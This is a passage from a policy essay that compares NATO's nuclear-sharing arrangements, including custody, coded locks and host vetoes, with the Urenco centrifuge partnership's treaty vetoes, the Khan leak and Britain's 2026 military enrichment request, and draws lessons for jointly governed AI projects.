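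1. NATO's supreme commander or a member government asks for permission to use a nuclear weapon.
2. The Nuclear Planning Group, in which the allies' defence ministers meet, approves the mission.
3. The US president authorises it. Under NATO's published rule, the British prime minister must do so too.
4. The American squadron at the base receives the order and the code, unlocks the bomb and releases it to the allied crew.
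5. The ally's government sends the aircraft, and other allies may send tankers or escorts with it.

An ally can request a nuclear strike, vote for it and have a crew ready, but its aircraft has no nuclear bomb until the US president agrees and the American squadron hands one over. The allies therefore cannot cause a weapon to be used (positive control), and any control they have is limited to preventing its use (negative control).

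### Custody that Congress called "fictional"

Before the Kennedy administration, it was sometimes unclear who really controlled the American nuclear weapons assigned to allies, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

Some officials worried especially about Jupiter, an American missile similar to Thor that went to Italy and Turkey. The host country would operate the missiles, and the United States would keep custody of the warheads. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned that this would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war by firing the missiles "in haste or error". He evidently thought American custody of the warheads would do little to prevent this. The United States and Turkey still signed an agreement in October 1959.

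After its members toured the storage sites in Europe early in 1960, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, called American custody of the weapons "fictional". Late that year its staff told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup in an unstable country might seize a poorly protected weapon and threaten their rivals with it. The staff considered this "a real threat in Turkey", where the army had overthrown the government in May. They had heard that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, twice came close to ordering all the weapons out during the coup. Norstad denied it and said officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date.

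The committee also feared that host troops might take weapons from the American guards and use them. A Turkish general had added to this fear by arguing at a cocktail party that NATO should launch a pre-emptive war. American custody was supposed to deny the allies positive control, but an ally that could overpower the guards would have it anyway.

The Pentagon used a physical dual-key system for the Jupiter missiles. Majnemer notes that the missiles in Italy needed a key from each country's personnel, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara promised the "best feasible methods of control" for Turkey, which probably meant the same system. The keys let the host country, as well as the United States, veto a launch, but gave it no say over the missiles' removal. Kennedy secretly traded the Jupiters away to end the Cuban missile crisis, without the Turkish government's knowledge. McNamara told Turkey's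 defence minister, Ilhami Sancar, that the United States had refused to discuss any comparison between the missiles in Turkey and Cuba with the Soviets, and presented the removal as a favour. Polaris missiles on American submarines in the Mediterranean would replace the Jupiters. They were a better weapon because the Soviet Union could not easily find them, but Turkey had no key to them and so could not veto their launch.

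### A lock with one code

The remedy for weak custody was a coded lock, the permissive action link (PAL). The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy issued on 6 June, ordered such locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. Kennedy attached a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might be meant to do, each technically harder than the one before:

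- stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign state that had seized it by force

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably solve the problem of the deranged individual and would certainly deter troops from acting without permission. But they could not guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless. That would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

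On most bombs and longer-range missiles, the lock was an electromechanical device that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile small enough for front-line troops, because engineers had nothing that suited it.

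Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for putting locks on the weapons. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at $23.4 million, which also covered weapons for American forces in Europe, including naval aircraft on carriers. The locks were therefore meant to restrict American officers as well as allied ones.

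How much a PAL restrains anyone depends on who has the number that unlocks it. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, from a distant headquarters to the American officer who guarded the weapon. In an emergency, headquarters could send it to that officer, and the weapon would be as ready, and as exposed, as it had been before the locks. The Thor warheads had involved the same choice between speed and custody.

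Before the PALs, the American veto depended on a guard and the host's veto on its pilots. The PALs let the United States keep a bomb unusable from thousands of miles away, even if the guard was overpowered or disobeyed orders. The host got no code of its own, so its veto was no stronger than before. It could still refuse to fly its own aircraft, but without a code it could not stop the Americans from unlocking a bomb for theirs.

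### Greece and Turkey in 1974

A permissive action link (PAL) locks a weapon against use but does not prevent its theft. A state that seized a locked bomb would have the nuclear material inside and time to try to bypass the lock.

In July 1974, Greece's military rulers staged a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island, bringing two allies that hosted American nuclear weapons close to war with each other. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". The need for this assurance suggests that the locks on the weapons were not a complete safeguard.

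The worry returned the next year, after Congress cut off military aid because Turkey had used American equipment in the invasion, and Turkey responded by closing American bases. At a White House meeting in August 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger described a plan to avoid a "nasty incident". The United States would tell the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then remove the weapons. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Turks had behaved responsibly, though "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably meaning the storage sites.

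Nobody is known to have tried to take a weapon in either year, so this is evidence that American officials were worried, not that a lock failed. The United States owned the weapons, guarded them and held the codes, but Schlesinger, its defence secretary, still thought it would need a cover story to remove them from a host that had turned unfriendly. The weapons in Greece stayed until 2001. American bombs are still at Incirlik, and the National Security Archive published its documents in 2019 because a quarrel over Syria had raised the same concern about some 50 bombs there.

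### A joint fleet, then a committee

The PALs did not give allies a share in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States offered them one through the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The members would have owned the fleet together, and each ship's crew would have come from at least three countries so that no government could take a ship for itself. A mixed crew served on an American destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, as a trial in 1964 and 1965 without serious trouble.

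The plan failed for political reasons. The United States would have kept a veto over firing, so its allies would have paid for missiles they could not use without American consent. The United States could still have fired its many other missiles without asking them. France opposed the plan, and Britain proposed a different force. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964.

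On custody, though, the Multilateral Force would have gone further than anything NATO has done. Allied sailors would have been on board every ship, giving West Germany and the other allies a solid veto over the force's 200 missiles. But a veto would have done little to ease the greater fear of many Europeans, that the United States would not fire when Europe needed it to.

NATO settled for consultation instead. It created the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, and every ally except France is now a member (Arab News, *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities*, 2026). A senior advisory body, the High Level Group, prepares its work and met in Helsinki in October (NATO, 2026).

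Consultation seems to have had the most effect on planning, well before any crisis. At a meeting of the group in Ankara in the late 1960s, McNamara argued that with 7,000 weapons in Europe, the alliance needed plans for using them in particular places. One idea was to block the mountain passes of eastern Turkey with nuclear mines. The ministers asked the supreme commander for a plan, which Turkey would review. Turkish officials hesitated for years, and the United States never put the mines there. Turkish reluctance may not have been the only reason, since the offer also depended on West Germany's attitude to such weapons. Still, a host can refuse a weapon it has not yet accepted by not signing an agreement, which is much easier than obstructing an ally in wartime.

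### Majnemer's question

Majnemer, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, asks whether the allies can still block the use of the weapons once they are in place and the US president has authorised it. The article covers only the American bombs in Europe. Because most of the current rules are secret, it relies on declassified Cold War agreements, historians' work on them, and NATO's public statements.

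Every member of the Nuclear Planning Group appears to have a formal veto, because a 2022 NATO factsheet states that a nuclear mission needs the group's "explicit political approval" and the group works by consensus. Majnemer finds this puzzling, because during the Cold War the United States refused to give the whole alliance a veto and promised only to consult allies if time and circumstances allowed. Consensus would be hard to reach even after a Russian nuclear strike, since some allies might prefer a conventional response.

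If the group rejected a nuclear mission and the president went ahead, the United States would lose little. Several allies that host no nuclear bombs, including Poland, Denmark, Hungary and the Czech Republic, have agreed to support nuclear missions with conventional aircraft, which would refuel the bombers, scout for them or attack air defences. These allies might refuse to support a mission that NATO had rejected, but the United States has its own aircraft for these jobs, and some of the allies might help anyway. Majnemer concludes that allies without bombs on their soil have few practical means of stopping a nuclear mission.

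#### What the agreements promise

Host countries have got more from the United States in separate agreements, though the terms vary widely. Italy bargained hard and in 1962 got a written promise that the decision to use the weapons "will be taken only in agreement" between the two governments. The text also repeats, almost exactly, the wording on NATO's Article 5 that Macmillan had obtained for Thor. The promise covered all American weapons in Italy, but only the Jupiter missiles had a second key to enforce it physically, and they were removed the following year.

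The American weapons in Canada were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians in 1963 that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". As prime minister he obtained a joint authorisation clause, despite objections from his own military that there would be no time to wait for two governments with enemy bombers overhead. The military largely got its way in the details. The agreement required consultation only "where practical", and an exchange of notes in 1965 listed emergencies in which the commander of the joint North American air defence could act without Canadian approval. These included a Soviet attack on North America, which was the main situation the weapons were intended for.

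West Germany, which had more reason than most to worry about invasion and nuclear war on its territory, got a limited promise of consultation in 1968. That year NATO also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the country that hosted a weapon and the country that would deliver it. This was not a formal veto, and Majnemer finds its practical meaning unclear. The agreements with the remaining hosts are still classified, so some hosts may have better terms than is publicly known.

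#### Pilots, runways and airspace

The most practical way for a host government to refuse to take part in a nuclear strike is to order its pilots to stay on the ground. Its aircraft then cannot deliver the bombs intended for them, just as a Thor missile could not be launched unless a British officer turned his key.

However, a host can refuse to deliver the bombs only where its own pilots would fly them. The estimates that Majnemer uses put 20 to 30 bombs at Aviano, where American crews would deliver them, and another 20 to 30 at Incirlik, where American aircraft would have to fly in to collect them. Those 40 to 60 bombs are about half of the roughly 100 in Europe, so the hosts' pilots could refuse to deliver at most the other half. Italy could keep the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi off its own aircraft, but that would not affect the bombs at Aviano, which is also in Italy. Even at a base like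 Ghedi, the United States could withhold the bombs from the host and deliver them with its own aircraft, or fly them to another country.

To prevent that, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American aircraft and personnel on the ground. Turkey is in the best position to do this because it does not let the United States keep combat aircraft at Incirlik permanently, so aircraft would have to fly in before any bomb could leave. But the host would have to act against an ally, perhaps by force and within hours, and Majnemer doubts that every host would be willing or able to do so.

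A host can also leave the scheme entirely. The American weapons left Canada in 1984, and Britain withdrew from the NATO mission in 2007. Leaving is the surest way to avoid taking part in a nuclear attack launched from a country's own soil, but it takes a long time and doesn't help once a crisis has begun. A government that gives up only the delivery role may end up with less control, since Turkey still has the bombs but no longer has pilots who could refuse to carry them. Majnemer notes that most people in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have long opposed hosting the bombs, but that their governments kept them. They did so partly because Poland and the Baltic states wanted the bombs to stay.

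#### Would a host refuse?

Majnemer thinks a refusal is quite possible. The hosts are no longer on the front line, as West Germany once was, so they have less to fear from a sudden invasion and relatively more to fear from escalation. A survey of Germans and Dutch people after Russia's invasion of Ukraine found that support for nuclear weapons had risen, but a majority still opposed using them, even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike. Turkey has fairly friendly relations with Russia and has blocked agreement in NATO before. In several host countries, parties that distrust NATO have gained influence.

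Majnemer mainly argues that this creates a dilemma. If the hosts' veto is real, Russia may reasonably expect one of them to use it, and the bombs will deter less. If it is not, a host could suffer retaliation for an attack it had opposed. During the Cold War NATO kept the procedure vague, and nobody had to choose. Hosts could accept this as long as they trusted the United States to defend their interests, keep its agreements and look after the weapons competently. Majnemer thinks the Trump administration has given them reason to doubt all three, for example by threatening the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland.

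So the hosts have some means of obstruction, but Majnemer considers it debatable whether these amount to a veto against a determined United States. That seems right, though it may overstate the hosts' power over about half of the bombs. The secret agreements could change the legal position but probably not the practical one, because even a stronger American promise to the hosts would leave the bombs in American vaults under American codes. The United States could withdraw a bomb from an allied squadron as readily as it cut off foreign users of its AI models in June.

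### More aircraft for the same bombs

The talks on new host countries that the *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 mainly concerned dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. Poland and the Baltic states were the most interested. One of the newspaper's sources said an agreement to expand nuclear hosting was not imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*).

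Poland and Lithuania confirmed they were taking part in the talks. But Poland denied any plan to host the weapons, which its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, called "an extremely serious matter". ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Polish analyst Artur Kacprzyk on a compromise he calls "nuclear sharing light", in which Polish aircraft would be certified to carry American bombs kept further west. The Polish crews would be a reserve in case Russia destroyed German or Dutch aircraft before they could take off.

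Poland seems to have chosen something like this. According to WP Wiadomości's *Polska bliżej Nuclear Sharing. Nasi piloci F-35 przejdą szkolenie* (2026), *Gazeta Wyborcza* reported in November, citing sources in NATO, that Polish F-35 pilots were to train with American nuclear bombs, which would not be stored in Poland. *Польских летчиков F-35 обучат работе с американскими ядерными бомбам* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Хартия'97, adds that Poland has applied to join the programme, the United States is still considering the application, and preparation could take about two years.

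In walberque's view, an ally that only certifies its aircraft for nuclear missions and stores no bombs needs just an arrangement between air forces, not an atomic energy agreement or a stockpile agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the National Security Archive's account of the Cold War, in which the United States could not train an allied unit in nuclear operations without an atomic energy agreement. Storing bombs in a new country would clearly require more than an arrangement between air forces, and walberque considers it highly unlikely for now.

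Poland could refuse to fly a nuclear mission, but it would have no bombs on its soil to obstruct, and it still could not use one unless the United States released it. Like Thatcher's ministers, the Polish government may want American commitment more than a veto.

The present hosts might lose some of their leverage if more allies' aircraft were certified for the mission. The five host countries that fly or plan to fly it themselves, including Britain, have 213 suitable F-35s in service or on order, by walberque's count. Certifying other allies' F-35s would raise the total to about 570 to 600 (walberque gives more than 600, but counts Belgium's aircraft twice). Kacprzyk describes the extra aircraft as a reserve against Russian attack, but they could equally be used if a host government refused to send its own pilots. If Belgium kept its crews at home, a Polish crew might be willing to go. That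 crew would still have to collect a bomb from a vault in another country, so a reluctant host could try to stop the mission by denying the use of its runways and airspace, but that is harder to do to an ally than withholding its own pilots.

Britain is rejoining the mission it left in 2007. It is buying 12 F-35As, the version that can carry a B61 internally, and will base them at Marham in Norfolk. The United States built bomb vaults at Marham when Britain retired its own air-dropped weapons, but never used them, and walberque presumes that the British aircraft would collect their bombs from Lakenheath. A British government could then keep its own 12 aircraft on the ground. But the United States also has its own F-15s and F-35s at Lakenheath, and Britain would have to rely on the understanding that their use is a joint decision, as Thatcher did with the cruise missiles.

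## Urenco: can partners share a product and keep the know-how closed?

NATO's host countries store American bombs without needing to know how to build them. Urenco's partners, however, had to pool the design of the gas centrifuge, which can also make bomb material, in order to sell enriched uranium together. A design is harder to share safely than a bomb, because guards and a coded lock can secure a bomb but can't stop an engineer from memorizing a design and taking that knowledge elsewhere.

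### From customers to competitors

In the mid-1950s France proposed that the new European Economic Community enrich uranium for itself. The United States then offered subsidised enrichment from its huge plants, and the Europeans accepted. Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte estimate in their critical history, *URENCO’s Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, that this delayed European cooperation on enrichment by 15 years. The risk of depending on one supplier became obvious in 1974, when the United States had sold more enrichment than its plants could deliver and stopped taking new orders for four years.

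By then Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had their own project. Urenco made its first commercial delivery in September 1975. In 1976 it produced only 60,000 separative work units, less than half of what one large power reactor needs in a year. By 2013 it had a capacity of 17.4 million units and 31 percent of the world market. The last big American plant of the old type had also closed by then.

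Urenco owed much of this to centrifuges, a better method than the gaseous diffusion used in the American plants. Diffusion forces uranium gas through porous barriers and takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment, while modern centrifuges take about 50. Urenco's success is encouraging for mid-sized countries that want to build AI together, because it shows that a small partnership can overtake a dominant supplier. But Urenco had almost 40 years to do it, in an industry that moves far more slowly than AI.

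### Three owners, three vetoes

The founding treaty, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), lets each country, or companies it nominates, hold an equal share of the joint business. A board runs the business commercially, under the Joint Committee of the three governments. Because the committee must be unanimous, each government has a veto over:

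- sending centrifuge information, equipment or enriched uranium out of the three countries
- licensing anyone to use the technology abroad
- changing the company's constitution or its ownership
- choosing sites for major plants
- settling questions about secrecy and inspections

The committee can give the company binding orders, but the managers decide nearly everything else. A Dutch government letter of December 2019, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, says that the state, as a shareholder, does not see the contracts Urenco signs. In March 2026 the German government told members of parliament that it too leaves business decisions to the company, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026).

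Forethought's plan for a US-led AI project also reserves a short list of major decisions for governments, but any one of Urenco's three governments can block a decision on Urenco's list. They probably found this easier to agree to because they had roughly similar influence, so none had to give up a dominant position to grant the others a veto.

When the partners cannot reach unanimity, the treaty provides for arbitration by a panel of three, whose ruling is final. But any government can prevent arbitration by objecting on security grounds, so it may be unavailable for the disputes that matter most.

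#### What the partners promised

Article III stops the partners from competing with their joint business. No government may exploit the centrifuge process commercially outside the partnership or help anyone else to do so. A government that wants to start new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the work to the joint business. If the business has not accepted within four months, the government may go ahead alone, but it must offer the business the results before using them. A partner can therefore develop a successor to the shared technology, but it cannot keep the work secret from the others without breaking the treaty.

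The same article protects the partners as customers. Urenco must do its best to fill every order from the three countries, and must fill an order if the country concerned supplies any extra money needed. The Netherlands could not, for example, have used its veto to leave German power stations without fuel. Anthropic's foreign customers had no comparable guarantee when the US government cut them off in June.

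Article VI limits military use in two ways. It bans making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and it requires the governments to ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a "non-nuclear-weapon State" acquire nuclear weapons. The term covers any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which includes West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain.

Article VII adds safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. Because they measure uranium, they cannot show whether someone has copied a drawing. The safeguards originally combined the system of Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, with Britain's own accounting and any checks that a government had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

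### The engineer from Amsterdam

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO worked on centrifuges as a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan had only a low-level security clearance, but he soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. In the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks there helping to translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and did not return to his job.

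Khan left with knowledge of the designs and the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from European suppliers, often legally, because export rules at the time covered many of them poorly. Bannink et al. describe a mixture of legal and illegal deals, and write that Khan's former teachers and colleagues helped him, some on purpose and some without realising it.

A Dutch government inquiry, which reported to parliament in 1980, could not establish exactly what Khan had copied, but it concluded that Pakistan had very probably obtained essential centrifuge knowledge through him. It blamed weak security. Khan had seen secret material that his clearance did not cover, and neither his employer nor the authorities had stopped him. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because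 the authorities had not served the summons properly.

The partners' security arrangements had made such a leak easier. Under an interim agreement signed at Almelo on the same day as the treaty, each country guarded shared documents through its own agency and rules, which had to meet a common minimum standard (Officiële bekendmakingen, 1970). A careless firm in any of the three countries could therefore expose the German designs it handled.

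Pakistan could get centrifuge information without any government approving the transfer or cheating. West Germany could veto any transfer of this information outside the three countries, but nobody asked the Joint Committee for permission. The governments had undertaken in Article VI to ensure that their technology would not help a country like Pakistan get nuclear weapons, but they could keep that promise only if a subcontractor in Amsterdam kept its documents away from an employee.

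Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It needed years to turn Khan's knowledge into working plants, which gave other governments time to notice and to block some of its purchases. By contrast, someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. Technology, knowledge and materials also went from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to Bannink and colleagues. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) record in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that agents of Iraq later stole Urenco technology too.

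The partners tightened their rules afterwards. They have had a common system of data protection since at least the mid-1990s, which their police and counter-intelligence services support. A treaty signed in Cardiff in 2005 requires each country to tell the others promptly about any loss or suspected leak of secret information, to investigate it and to report the results. Citizens of other countries may not see information graded confidential or higher unless the governments agree. Each country must also count its most secret documents once a year. These terms are in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

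Hibbs and Rengifo consider the present protections relatively robust. Their evidence is mainly the rules and the people who enforce them, so it does not prove that nobody has broken the rules. But the changes address the weakness Khan exploited, because a lapse in one country now formally concerns all the others.

### Machines without drawings

Later participants got less of the technology than the founders had. Black-box supply means providing working equipment without the knowledge needed to build it. Urenco used this approach to put plants in countries much stronger than the Netherlands.

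The United States came first, signing the Treaty of Washington with the three governments in 1992. The treaty was meant to create a framework for a joint venture on American soil that would use the European process, according to the preamble in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012). The plant, in New Mexico, began operating in 2010. The United States accepted European centrifuges whose design it would not control, four decades after Europeans had depended on American enrichment.

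France wanted centrifuges to replace its old diffusion plant. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, the French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, took half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Urenco kept the other half. ETC took over all of Urenco's centrifuge knowledge, and it designs and makes the machines that both owners use to compete with each other. France got a seat on a new four-government committee, which also decides unanimously. France also promised that plants on its territory using ETC's technology would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs and would stay under IAEA safeguards.

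The Treaty of Cardiff lets companies own the centrifuge technology without learning its secrets. Areva and Urenco may have as many centrifuges as they certify they need, so neither has to worry that the other will cut off its supply. But the governments must ensure that owning shares does not give a company access to secret information. Since 2006 this has applied to Urenco as well as Areva. In principle, Hibbs and Rengifo write, every plant with ETC's machines is a black box to the company that runs it.

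In practice, ETC does not keep the centrifuge design completely secret from outsiders. American nuclear regulators had to know enough about the centrifuges to judge whether the New Mexico plant was safe, so ETC gave secret design information to a small number of them and to a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary. The people who assemble the machines also have to know something about them. Any supplier that wants outsiders to vouch for its equipment will have to make similar exceptions, and each exception adds to the number of people who could leak information.

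#### Eurodif's shareholders

Another European venture, Eurodif, kept its know-how closed from the start. France founded it in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and its single plant, at Tricastin in southern France, opened in 1979. The foreign shareholders helped pay for the plant and were entitled to shares of its enriched uranium, but they had no right to the diffusion technology, which France kept.

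| Participant | What it got | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco's founding countries | Equal ownership, pooled research, a veto over transfers | Freedom to use the process commercially on their own |
| France, under the Treaty of Cardiff | Half of ETC for its nuclear company, centrifuges on request, a veto over transfers | Access to the designs through its company's shares |
| United States, under the Treaty of Washington | A working plant on its territory | The designs, apart from what a few regulators and plant staff needed |
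| Eurodif's foreign shareholders | A share of the output | The technology or a plant at home |

No leak from Eurodif comparable to Khan's is known, but its structure may not be the only reason. A diffusion plant is unattractive to copy in secret because it is enormous and uses so much power. If a simple bomb requires 10,000 separative work units of enrichment, diffusion would use about 25 million kilowatt-hours and centrifuges about half a million.

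Eurodif's shareholders also had little protection if they fell out with France. Iran bought Sweden's 10 percent stake in 1975. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France quarrelled over money and deliveries, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iran had no enrichment machines of its own and lacked the know-how to build any, so the value of its stake depended on France's willingness to honour it. Iran later built its enrichment programme on the technology that Khan had taken from Urenco.

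A government that joins an AI project as a customer with shares would be in a similar position to Eurodif's investors. Black-box supply is somewhat better, because the equipment is in the customer's country and the supplier cannot easily take it back. But the customer still needs the supplier for replacements and improvements, and has no say in what the supplier does elsewhere.

### The Brazilian contract

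The founders' veto had its first serious test over Brazil. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil several nuclear power stations and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. Urenco was to enrich uranium for the reactors. Brazil was under military rule and had not joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

Many Dutch politicians objected to supplying Brazil with enriched uranium. The uranium would be far too weakly enriched for a bomb, but reactors produce plutonium, and the Dutch parliament wanted firm international control over what Brazil did with that plutonium. Because exports of enriched uranium needed a unanimous decision, the Netherlands could have blocked the deliveries on its own.

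The Dutch government consented in 1978, after the partners had agreed to seek arrangements for storing the plutonium under international control. West Germany had a major export contract at stake, and Britain wanted the business too. West Germany was also preparing to build its own plant at Gronau. Uranium from Gronau would still have needed Dutch approval under the treaty, but a partner with its own plant has less to lose if the partnership breaks up. If the Dutch had flatly refused, they might have lost their place in Urenco.

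Urenco had to expand to supply Brazil. Philips, Shell and other companies owned 45 percent of the Dutch holding in Urenco, but they declined to put in more money for what Bannink and colleagues call a "giant and much criticised contract". The Dutch state therefore funded the expansion, even though its parliament had resisted the contract. It invested the equivalent of 214 million euros and guaranteed a loan, and its share of the holding rose to 98.9 percent by 1980.

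The Dutch had a legal veto, and it probably led to some conditions that Brazil would not otherwise have faced. But using it fully would have put the partnership at risk. This kind of veto works better for bargaining over terms than for stopping a partner from doing something it badly wants to do. An AI partnership would probably have the same problem the first time one member wanted to sell access to a government that another member distrusted.

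### Selling the shares

In 2013 all of Urenco's owners were preparing to sell. RWE and E.ON had wanted to sell for over a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power settled the matter for them. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt. The Dutch government had preferred to keep its one-third share for security reasons, but in May it agreed to sell too, because it worried that it could not protect the public interest if it stayed on with new co-owners. Selling the whole company together would also raise the price, since the buyer would get control.

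The sale raised the question of how much control the governments would need if they no longer owned anything. The Dutch answer was a great deal. Hibbs and Rengifo list the rights that the Netherlands wanted the three governments to keep:

- approving each shareholder and the size of its stake
- taking away a shareholder's votes
- having a say in hiring directors, and dismissing any who created a security risk
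- overseeing new enrichment contracts
- vetoing later sales of shares and changes to the company's structure

The other sellers and some interested buyers told the Dutch that nobody would want shares on those terms. Germany also required that the three governments remain able to enforce the Treaty of Almelo under any new owners, according to a later government reply published by the Deutscher Bundestag. In the Netherlands, Socialists and Christian Democrats wanted the government to look again at buying 51 percent of Urenco instead of selling, but a majority in parliament voted against this.

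Hibbs and Rengifo thought the Dutch worried too much. They argued that new shareholders would not see any secret designs, because the governments controlled access to them through committees on which shareholders had no seat. A shareholder also could not get a plant built in its own country unless all three governments agreed. This argument is persuasive about know-how, but less so about what the company does for its owners' governments, where the treaties leave gaps and shareholders' votes may decide the matter.

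The sale did not go through, and in 2026 the same three owners each still held a third. The episode is also relevant to Bostrom's proposal to spread control of AI by selling voting shares in the companies that develop it. Governments that care about a technology will want rights that override those of shareholders, and the more of these rights they keep, the less the shares are worth to anyone else.

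### Fuel for British submarines

Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which Britain has not produced since 1962, relying on the United States instead. But the United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium altogether in 1992, has no plant that can make it and has been fuelling its navy from old stocks. In November 2024 the British government announced that it was exploring ways to make reactor fuel for defence purposes again. It promised to respect the NPT and its 1995 moratorium on making new material for weapons (UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024)).

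On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to support the British navy. Britain and two other governments had created the company to fuel power stations.

#### Why the treaties allow it

The best public account of the legal position is *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, an analysis on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. It finds that the treaties restrict military enrichment but do not make it illegal for Britain.

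Article VI bans weapons-grade uranium for bombs but not for submarine reactors, although the material is identical. The rest of the article guards against the spread of weapons to countries that lack them, and Britain has had them since 1952. Article III bans only commercial use of the centrifuges outside the partnership, and supplying a navy with fuel is not commercial. The Treaty of Cardiff has the same gaps.

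Britain could in theory make the fuel at Urenco's existing British plant, Capenhurst. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it could legally withdraw the military material from IAEA safeguards. But the panel considers it unlikely that the partners would let a civilian company's plant make military material. A separate government plant would be more practical. Urenco would not own it, and the safeguards required by Article VII would not apply, but it would need ETC's centrifuges.

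Such a plant would make the purpose limit hard to check. Britain would be producing uranium suitable for bombs while promising not to use it in them, and it would have to show where the uranium went to be believed. Even if all of it went into submarines, the new supply could free up older stocks for warheads.

#### How the partners could still refuse

Neither government committee has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of its own members. The partners' remaining option is to act through ETC. Urenco and Orano own it equally, so the Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives in the company to vote against supplying a military plant. Areva and Urenco are guaranteed centrifuges for their own enrichment, but the panel's analysis concludes that this guarantee would not cover a British military plant.

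This would be a veto under company law on a subject that the governments' treaties do not cover. Because the vote would take place in a boardroom, parliaments and the public might never learn how anyone had voted. The veto's strength is also uncertain, because Urenco has three owners but votes in ETC as one shareholder. Whether a single dissatisfied owner could block a decision depends on the rules the owners have agreed among themselves.

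Both sides could cite the treaties. Under Article IV of the Treaty of Almelo, a government may use information received from the others only for the purposes of the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The Treaty of Cardiff has a similar clause. On that basis, a Dutch or German objector could argue that a military plant built on shared know-how needs the partners' consent. Britain could point to another clause of the Treaty of Cardiff, which requires the governments to ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. Neither argument is decisive, since the first depends on what the partners have agreed and the second is subject to the rest of the treaty.

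#### The Dutch reply

The Dutch government did not try to use any of this. On the day of Urenco's announcement, Foreign Minister Berendsen told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). Berendsen said that Urenco was therefore obliged to cooperate, that its involvement was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

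If Britain did reserve that right, the reservation would answer the objection under Article IV, because the partners would have "otherwise agreed" from the start. The treaty's wording fits the claim, since it leaves room for a British defence programme. But according to the panel's analysis, it is unclear whether anyone wrote the reservation down. A memo sent with the Dutch letter said the government could not publish further details because of the nature of the subject. The government gave no sign that it would ask parliament to approve the request.

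The Netherlands had debated the Treaty of Cardiff for two years, and one European expert had told Hibbs and Rengifo that the country "would say no" to any shareholder who pushed for a risky decision. By 2026 the partners' interests had changed, although the purpose limit had been the same since 1970. The request that year came from an ally and founding partner while Russia was at war in Europe, and the Dutch government had its own reasons to want the request to succeed.

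France is very unlikely to object. Its plant at Tricastin already uses ETC's centrifuges to enrich uranium for French naval reactors, although to a much lower level than British submarines need.

#### Germany's position

The German government had made no public statement on the request when the panel's analysis appeared. It could not easily use the boardroom veto, which might stop a British military plant, because RWE and E.ON hold the German shares in the companies. The government has a vote in the two committees, but the treaties give it no clear power there to stop such a plant. In August the German newspaper *taz* was still asking whether Berlin could veto Urenco's move into the nuclear arms industry (Wyputta (2026), in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*).

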